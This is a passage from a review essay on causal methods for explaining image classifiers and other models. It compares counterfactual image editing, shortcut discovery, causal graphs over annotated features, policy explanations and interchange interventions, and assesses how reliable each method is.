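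- The output merges photos that the label separates, such as wolves and dogs in the snow. The classifier therefore ignores something relevant.

This locates the shortcut, though someone still has to look at the photos and notice that the difference is snow.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe a method that in effect searches for the first kind of disagreement. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.) A program edits an image until the classifier's output changes, and a "teacher", who can be a person or a more reliable model, decides whether the feature that matters has changed too. One example is a classifier for blond hair, trained on photos of celebrities that include few blond men. They call the edited image a true counterfactual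 if the hair has turned dark, and a false one if a blond woman has become a blond man, because then the output has changed but the correct label has not. They add the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels and retrain the classifier. A search that only looks for changes in the output can miss the second kind of disagreement. Finding that kind would require changing the animal and checking whether the output stays the same.

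The opposite mistake is to assume that a feature that causes a classifier's output also causes the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, warn that a feature's effect on a model's prediction reflects an association in the data, and study the extra conditions under which it shows that the feature directly causes the outcome. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) edit images of tumours to show what changes a classifier's output. They present the edits as explanations of the classifier, not as evidence about biology. One of their classifiers, which predicts a genetic marker in colorectal cancer, scored only .73 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so there was little reason to treat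 the features that changed its output as facts about the disease.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) edits images without using a classifier. Its program compares two sets of images, such as scans of patients and of healthy people, and edits an image by swapping only the factors that distinguish the sets. He and Gori consider it an advantage that the results are less sensitive to a classifier's biases, but someone who wants to explain a classifier needs the edits to reveal those biases. The method may not avoid the shortcut in the wolf example either, because snow is one of the main differences between the wolf and dog photos.

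### Changing one feature at a time

It is hard to swap the animal in a photo without changing the background. A large wolf covers more of the snow than the small dog it replaces. If the classifier detects snow by counting white pixels, covering more snow might change its output, and so might using a wolf with white fur. "Put a wolf in the photo" would then be an ambiguous manipulation, like setting someone's total cholesterol.

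Some features can't be separated by location. Sani and colleagues give the example of a bird's wing shape and wing pattern, which occupy the same part of the image. A heat map that highlights the wing can't show which of them affects the classifier's output, but an experiment that repaints the wing without changing its outline could.

Žigutytė and colleagues studied two features that share every pixel in an image of a tissue sample, the colour of the stain and the structure of the tissue. Their edits often changed both, so for each pair of original and edited images they made two hybrids, one with the original tissue and the new stain, and one with the new tissue and the original stain. They ran the classifier on all four images to measure the effect of changing the stain before the tissue and the effect of changing it afterwards. They took the average of these two effects as the stain's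 contribution.

Across 108 patients, edits towards the genetic marker raised the classifier's score by a median of 8.9 on a log-odds scale. The median contribution was 7.4 from tissue and 1.1 from stain (medians don't have to add up), so stain affects the output, but less than tissue does. Žigutytė and colleagues warn that their method of transferring stain may not separate it perfectly from tissue structure, so the split is approximate.

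Anyone who intervenes on a feature must also specify what else may change with it. An editor adding snow to a picture of a wolf could change only the ground to white, or could include all the effects of real snow, such as hiding the wolf's paws and reflecting light onto its belly. Both interventions are legitimate, but they address different questions and may give different results. Sani and colleagues prefer the second kind for medical images. They suggest adding fluid to a chest X-ray in a physiologically realistic way, with only the changes that the fluid itself would cause.

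Occasionally, researchers already have images that differ in the feature of interest and don't need to edit them. Sani and colleagues describe a study that used images of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings, and found that the markings affected a commercial skin cancer classifier's diagnosis. A cruder comparison involved Google's image-labelling service, which gave the label "gun" to a photo of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. After someone roughly recoloured the hand to make the skin lighter, the label became "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, but it is only one photo, and a rough recolouring may change more than skin colour.

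### Do the edited images look real?

Generative models can now make edits that specialists struggle to detect. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues added signs of diabetic eye disease to photos of healthy retinas and removed them from photos of diseased ones. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the edited photo from sets of three. They were right 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. In a second test, five ophthalmologists correctly diagnosed 81% of real photos and 78% of edited ones, although the edited photos were ones that had fooled most participants in the first test.

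When an ordinary classifier alone guided the edits, the new lesions were hardly noticeable. Ilanchezian and colleagues got visible lesions only by adding a second classifier with adversarial training, which was less accurate (its average accuracy across the two classes was 74%, against 81% for the ordinary one). They combined the two so that the edits stayed close to those the ordinary classifier would produce. The resulting images show realistic changes that alter the output, but these are probably not the smallest changes that would do so. They also depend partly on the second classifier and on the image generator.

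### Freight cars and rail tracks

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) went a step further in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, by searching for the features that a classifier uses without a list of suspects. Their main example is a classifier that distinguishes photos of freight cars from photos of passenger cars. They started with a public "dictionary" of 6,144 directions in the internal space of CLIP, a widely used vision model. Each direction is supposed to correspond to one visual concept. The search then has four steps:

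1. Approximate the classifier's score with a weighted sum of as few directions as possible.
2. For each photo and each of these directions, move the photo along the direction, towards the other class, as far as any real photo goes.
3. If the approximation predicts that the output will change, generate the edited photo.
4. Run the real classifier on it. Count the edit only if the output changes and the edited photo has moved the right way along the chosen direction.

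The third and fourth steps matter because the approximation is often wrong. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers chose training photos that would make a jet of water a shortcut. The approximation predicted 444 output changes for the water-jet direction. The real classifier changed its output in 109 cases, and 92 passed the final check. No other direction had as many as 92, so the search still found the planted shortcut. The direction with the second most predicted changes had 309, but only 4 passed.

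For the freight cars, the top direction concerned the body of the car, which is what the classifier should use. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified changes, and graffiti came third. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. In a third test, with crocodiles and lizards, some edits reversed the output by replacing the rocks behind a lizard with grass and leaving the lizard unchanged. This is very similar to the wolf example.

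Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on edited photos with the correct labels. For the boats, accuracy on photos without a water jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy on photos with one rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%. This supports the claim that the classifier had relied on the jet. For the freight cars, accuracy averaged over photos of each class with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. There were few errors to correct, since the classifier had misjudged only 2 of the 45 test photos with tracks.

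The evidence about tracks is weaker than the evidence about water jets. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the track edits often rearrange the whole scene, and many leave no car in the picture. The final check confirms that the photo moved along the "tracks" direction, but not that everything else stayed the same. CFL's manipulator lacks this check too. When the car disappears as the tracks appear, either change could have caused the new output. The classifier does label an empty track a freight car, so the tracks probably matter, but an edit that added tracks beneath an unchanged passenger car would be more convincing.

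The first author also decided which directions in the two ImageNet tests, the train cars and the boats, were shortcuts. Bender and colleagues list a blinded study with other people as future work. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for people's judgments, according to *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026). Across three datasets, the standard quality measures for counterfactual explanations generally correlated weakly with people's ratings.

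## Do high-level causal explanations of classifiers work?

No published study appears to run CFL itself on a trained classifier. Sani and colleagues decided against it for the reasons described earlier. The evidence on high-level causal explanations therefore comes from methods that share CFL's aim but relax some of its requirements. People supply the features in some of these methods, and an algorithm learns them in others.

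### A causal graph over named features

Sani and colleagues take images that people have annotated with readable features, such as a bird's wing shape, and record the classifier's output for each image. They then learn a causal graph whose variables are the features and the output. They assume that the true label influences the features, the features influence the pixels, and the pixels determine the output. The graph leaves out the true label and any feature that nobody annotated, so it must allow for hidden common causes.

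The algorithm they use, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), works from patterns of statistical independence. It begins with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes an edge if the two variables are independent, either across all the images or among images that match on some of the other features. It then works out as many directions as it can, given that the output can't change the image. An edge between a feature and the output can end up in four states:

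| Edge | Meaning | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Feature → output | The feature is a cause | Some change to the feature would change the output |
| Feature ↔ output | The two share a hidden common cause, and the feature is not a cause | Changing the feature alone would not change the output |
| Feature o→ output | The feature may be a cause, but FCI can't rule out a hidden common cause | The feature is worth testing |
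| No edge | The two are independent, at least among images that match on certain other features | Any effect must pass through other recorded features |

These readings depend on faithfulness, so two effects that happen to cancel could mislead the algorithm.

Suppose the wolf classifier sometimes misses snow, equally often in photos of wolves and of dogs. If annotators recorded both the animal and the snow, FCI would remove the edge between the animal and the output, because the animal doesn't help predict the output once we know whether the photo has snow. If they recorded only the animal, the edge would stay and FCI would mark the animal as a possible cause. That is more cautious than treating the correlation as causal, but an auditor still wouldn't learn about the snow.

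### A test with known causes

Sani and colleagues tested the method on a variation of CFL's bars example that adds circles and triangles. Vertical bars make horizontal bars more likely, while horizontal bars and circles both make triangles more likely. In the classifier, a neural network detects the four shapes and a logistic regression combines the detections into a label. The regression's weights are 1.56 for a horizontal bar and 1.28 for a vertical one, but only .09 for a circle and .07 for a triangle. With these weights, the label is positive only when both bars are present, and adding a circle and a triangle doesn't change it.

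Triangles still predict the output well. In this simulation, they appear in about 62% of images with a horizontal bar and 17% without one. Sani and colleagues then hid the horizontal bar from FCI to imitate an incomplete list of features. The algorithm marked the vertical bar as a possible cause and drew a double-headed arrow between the triangle and the output, which is correct.

FCI could rule out the triangle as a cause of the output only because of the circles. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles influenced the output, images with circles would get a different mix of outputs. They don't, so the link between triangles and the output must come from something that nobody recorded. The double-headed arrow also usefully shows that the list of features is incomplete, though it doesn't identify what is missing.

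If the annotators had not recorded circles, FCI would have left the triangle as a possible cause. FCI can give a definite answer only if the annotations include a feature that plays the circle's role, and one simulation can't show how often real annotations do.

### Birds and X-rays

For the first real test, Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort 3,538 photos of birds into nine groups, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers. It classified about 87% of test photos correctly. They condensed 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 features and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. FCI most often identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as definite or possible causes of the network's output.

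They conclude that wing colour is not an important cause, but their categories make this hard to judge. Blue, yellow and red wings count as one colour in their data, and grey, black and brown wings as another. A classifier could therefore rely heavily on the difference between yellow and blue without the colour variable showing it.

The second test used 240 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The features were seven findings a program extracted from radiologists' reports. The network classified about 75% of the 55 test images correctly. Over 100 resamples, the most stable possible causes of its output were infiltration, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring, since all three matter clinically in pneumonia.

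The choice of images weakens this evidence. The healthy X-rays had reports that listed no findings, so all seven findings appear only in the pneumonia group. Anything else that distinguished the two groups, such as the type of scanner, could influence the classifier and make the findings predict its output. FCI is supposed to allow for this, but the stability scores count definite and possible causes together, so a high score doesn't mean FCI ruled out a hidden common cause.

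Sani and colleagues didn't check the graphs by editing images of birds or lungs. They designed the method for auditors who may have only a list of a classifier's predictions, and then a graph learned from observational data may be the best available option. An auditor who can run the classifier could use the graph to choose which features to test directly.

### Comparison with attribution methods

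They also applied two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, to the bird images and X-rays. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the regions that count for or against the prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the pixels using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Both methods highlighted parts of the bird or large areas of the lung. Neither could separate features that occupy the same place, as in the earlier wing example.

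This is a limitation of heat maps, but the comparison doesn't show that the graph is more accurate. Sani and colleagues judged a few selected images by eye, and nobody knows the true causes for these two classifiers. They didn't report running LIME or SHAP on the simulated shapes, where the true causes are known. The methods also have different purposes, since LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time and the graph describes the classifier's behaviour across many images.

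Shapley values can also be calculated for named features, and one version accounts for causal relationships. Sani and colleagues show that even this version can give wrong values when a feature is missing. In their example, the output depends partly on the product of two correlated features, Z₁ and Z₃. If nobody recorded Z₃, this version assigns Z₁ a contribution of zero for an image with an average value of Z₁. The correct contribution is minus half the covariance of the two features, multiplied by the weight of their product.

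### Who names the features?

The main objection to the graph method is that someone has to supply the features, which is the step CFL was meant to automate. If rail tracks are not among the supplied features, FCI can't show that a train classifier uses them. At best, a double-headed arrow would indicate that something is missing.

Sani and colleagues looked for a way around this and didn't find one. Object detectors can label images automatically, but only with categories people have already defined. Methods that compress images without labels produce coordinates that may not correspond to anything a person would recognise or could change. Sani and colleagues suspect that human judgement may be indispensable here, and even desirable for checking particular biases. This seems right for an audit of whether skin colour affects a label, but it is less helpful when the worry is a shortcut nobody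 has thought of.

### Learning the features from the classifier

Earlier researchers had tried to learn the features instead. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, compressed a network's internal activations into a smaller set of "concepts" and intervened on them to estimate how much each affected the output. One concept, "level4_feat6", had an expected causal effect of about .17, but someone would have to look at many pictures to work out what it stood for.

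O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), developed a method that needs no access to the network's layers, though it does need the classifier's gradients. They train a generative model that produces images from two sets of independent factors, α and β. Training maximises

I(α; Y) + λ · D

The first term measures how much information the α factors carry about the classifier's output Y. The second measures how closely the generated images resemble the real data, and λ sets its weight. The α factors should therefore control the image features that affect Y, while the β factors control everything else. Information normally measures prediction rather than causation, but here it measures both because the factors are independent of each other and nothing else influences them.

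One experiment applied this method to a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, using one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits and changed the classifier's output. Changing the β factors altered features such as thickness and slant but not the output. On pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomizing an α factor greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomizing a β factor had almost no effect.

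This result shows that the training worked, but it is a weak test of the explanation because it measures α's influence on the output, which the training objective already rewards. The experiment didn't test whether a person correctly understands what α stands for.

Requiring the factors to be independent causes another problem. In the wolf example, the animal and the snow are strongly correlated, so they can't be two separate factors. A model could reproduce the photos perfectly by using α for the snow and β for whether the animal matches the background (a wolf with snow, or a dog without it). The animal matches the background in 90% of the photos with snow and 90% of those without, so these two factors are independent. But changing α while holding β fixed would turn a wolf in the snow into a dog on grass. The output would change, as it should, but the viewer still couldn't tell whether the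 animal or the snow caused the change.

The more recent image-editing methods in the previous section also use generative models to change an image and see how the classifier's output changes, but they work on realistic photographs and medical images. Some try to separate features that change together.

### Explaining a policy by disturbing it

The method closest to CFL in spirit explains the behaviour of agents rather than image classifiers. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, want to know why a trained policy, a program that chooses actions in order to earn rewards, succeeds or fails. Their method has three steps:

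1. Run the policy many times, adding a small random shift to every action before it takes effect.
2. Record the states, the actions and the total reward Y.
3. Learn a single high-level cause Z, calculated from the states and actions, and a rule that translates shifts in the actions into shifts in Z. The simple model, in which Z influences Y, should respond to the shifts as the real system does.

The third step is an approximate form of causal abstraction. Kekić and colleagues keep Z readable by building it as a sum of contributions from each variable at each moment, which they can display as a heat map. They point out two differences from CFL. Their interventions nudge the system instead of fixing its state, and their high-level variable is continuous instead of a set of groups.

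They first tested the method on ten random artificial systems with known solutions, and it recovered the correct high-level cause. They then applied it to policies for swinging a pendulum upright. For one policy, the heat map indicated higher rewards when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. This bias was surprising because the task is symmetrical, but comparing the average rewards from the two starting positions confirmed it. For a second policy, the method indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would help. Recordings showed that this policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full turn to recover.

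The most complex test was a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis with artificial muscles. The learned cause associated high rewards with swinging back before the ball arrived and low rewards with swinging forward too early. It also indicated that balls were harder to return if they landed near the net or travelled towards the table's outer edge. In a plot of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it and more passed on the outer side than the inner, which is consistent with this.

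These specific findings about the policies' weaknesses could help improve the training. But the random shifts applied only to the actions. The finding about difficult balls comes from natural differences between launches, so it has no more experimental support than an ordinary comparison.

Kekić and colleagues also prove that if an exact solution exists, it is unique apart from its scale and starting point. This matters because an explanation would mean little if a completely different one fitted equally well. But the proof assumes an exact match under every possible shift of every state and action. In the experiments, they shifted only the actions and got an approximate match, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the heat maps for the pendulum or the robot are the only good ones.

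The method would also be harder to apply to images. The pendulum's variables were its angle, its speed and the torque, which are already meaningful. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that for a policy that receives images, the method might need an extra step, such as dividing each image into objects, for the heat maps to make sense.

### Exact causes of a single prediction

The methods so far describe a system's general behaviour. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know the reason for that one decision. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, calculate every such reason exactly, using a definition of "actual cause" by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features caused a prediction if:

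1. The features had their values and the network made the prediction.
2. Changing the features would have changed the prediction, if necessary while holding some others at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The user must also supply a causal model of the features. In the paper's example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of .66, and a score of .5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Changing expenses from high to low reduces the score to .41, so high expenses are a cause on their own. Changing only the cashflow doesn't bring the score below .5, because the causal model implies that this applicant would then have unsecured exposure. If the applicant is kept without unsecured exposure, the score falls below .5, so negative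 cashflow also counts as a cause.

The example oddly implies that fixing an applicant's cashflow would create unsecured exposure. This implication comes from how the example represents unknown background factors, which can reverse the result of an equation. It illustrates the main objection to the method, which is that different equations could change the explanation even if the network stayed the same.

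The calculation is difficult because each feature can have one of three roles. It can be part of the cause, stay at its actual value, or respond to the change through the causal model. With 28 features, this gives 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm avoids checking them one by one by leaving some roles undecided and calculating a range that must contain every resulting score. If the whole range is above the threshold, the algorithm discards all those combinations at once. If the whole range is below the threshold, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it assigns one more role and tries again.

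In tests on artificial causal models, the algorithm finished every case with up to 28 features within three minutes, while checking all the combinations was not feasible above 20 features. Whenever both methods finished, they found the same causes. About 69% of the completed cases had more than one minimal cause, so a program that reported only one would often have left out an equally valid cause. A version that ignored the causal relations between features and treated them as independent recovered only a third of the correct minimal causes.

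*Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) takes the opposite approach for images, analysing a model in which no pixel influences any other. This makes sense for pixels because anyone can change one without changing the others. Income and expenses can't be separated in this way, and neither can most of the high-level features that people would want in an explanation.

Strobel and colleagues also tried a real application, training a network on data from the US food assistance programme to flag households whose benefits might contain errors. They based the causal model on the programme's regulations. The algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds per household. The median number of causes was 23 with the causal model and 50 when the features were treated as independent. In the latter case, 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. The shorter list is an improvement, but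 23 causes is still a lot for a caseworker to read.

### Testing explanations inside the network

Researchers with full access to a network can also intervene on its internal activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes the formal relation introduced earlier as a foundation for this work. Researchers suggest a simple algorithm that the network might be using, then test whether changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables.

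One standard task gives a network four items and asks whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The network might compute whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct output is "no". The researcher runs the network on a second input whose left pair doesn't match, copies the activations that supposedly hold the result for the left pair, and inserts them into the first run. Under the proposed algorithm, both results are now "no match", so the output should change to "yes".

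Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. Information about the left pair may be spread over many neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search first learns a transformation of the activations that gathers this information in a few coordinates. Geiger and colleagues allow only linear transformations, essentially rotations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why that restriction matters. It proves that if any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some pattern of activations leads to each possible output. In effect, an unrestricted transformation can carry out the computation that the explanation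 attributes to the network. It can identify the inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output.

Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like "Ann and Tom went home. Tom gave the keys to". The proposed algorithm first identifies the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear transformation, the interchange accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. They measured this on swaps they had not used to train the transformation, so the transformation can't have simply memorised the answers.

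Linear transformations gave more sensible results. On the same task, they reached near-perfect accuracy only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that a linear match is evidence about the network, especially if the researcher also tries the same transformation on an untrained network. But Sutter and colleagues note that networks seem to store some information non-linearly, which a linear search could miss, and that there is no principled rule for how flexible the transformation should be.

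The practical result is also less general than the theorem. In the matching task, one proposed algorithm copies the first item before calculating the answer. Even with the non-linear transformation, its accuracy stayed at around 50%, which is no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think a more powerful transformation would have succeeded.

This resembles the circular explanation that CFL gives when the effect is a classifier's label. In both cases, the explanation is informative only if the researcher restricts the allowed functions, for example to features that people can name or to linear directions.

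### How the methods compare

| Method | Who supplies the features | Real interventions | Confounding | Check of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues | People, through annotations | None | Allows for hidden causes, but often can't rule them out | One simulation with known causes |
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | A generative model, though people must interpret them | Yes, on generated images | Assumes independent factors | Drop in accuracy after changing a factor |
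| Kekić and colleagues | An algorithm, from measurements that already have names | Yes, random shifts in actions | Removed for actions, but not for states | Artificial systems with known solutions, and comparisons of episodes |
| Strobel and colleagues | People, along with a causal model | Yes, calculated from the causal model and the network | Depends on the causal model | Exhaustive search |
| Geiger and colleagues | The researcher, who proposes an algorithm | Yes, on activations | None, since the network's computation is fully visible | Share of swaps with the predicted output |

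Of the checks in the last column, the exhaustive search is the strictest, but it confirms only that the algorithm correctly applied a definition to a given causal model. The algorithm would have passed even if the equations for food assistance had been wrong. A high share of successful swaps can come from the transformation, as happened with the untrained language models.

The simulated shapes are a better test of an explanation because the researchers knew what the classifier used. Bender and colleagues did something similar with photographs by planting the water-jet shortcut. However, the researchers in both tests also made sure that the right answer could be found. Sani and colleagues recorded the circles that let FCI rule out the triangle, and the dictionary that Bender and colleagues searched already had a direction for water jets.

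The published numbers also don't show which method is best, since each study used its own task and mostly compared its method with different alternatives. A fairer comparison would give several methods the same classifiers, each with a shortcut that the people running the methods didn't know about, and count how many true and false causes each method reported. Some of the shortcuts should be absent from the annotations and the dictionaries, because a method like CFL would be most useful for finding those.
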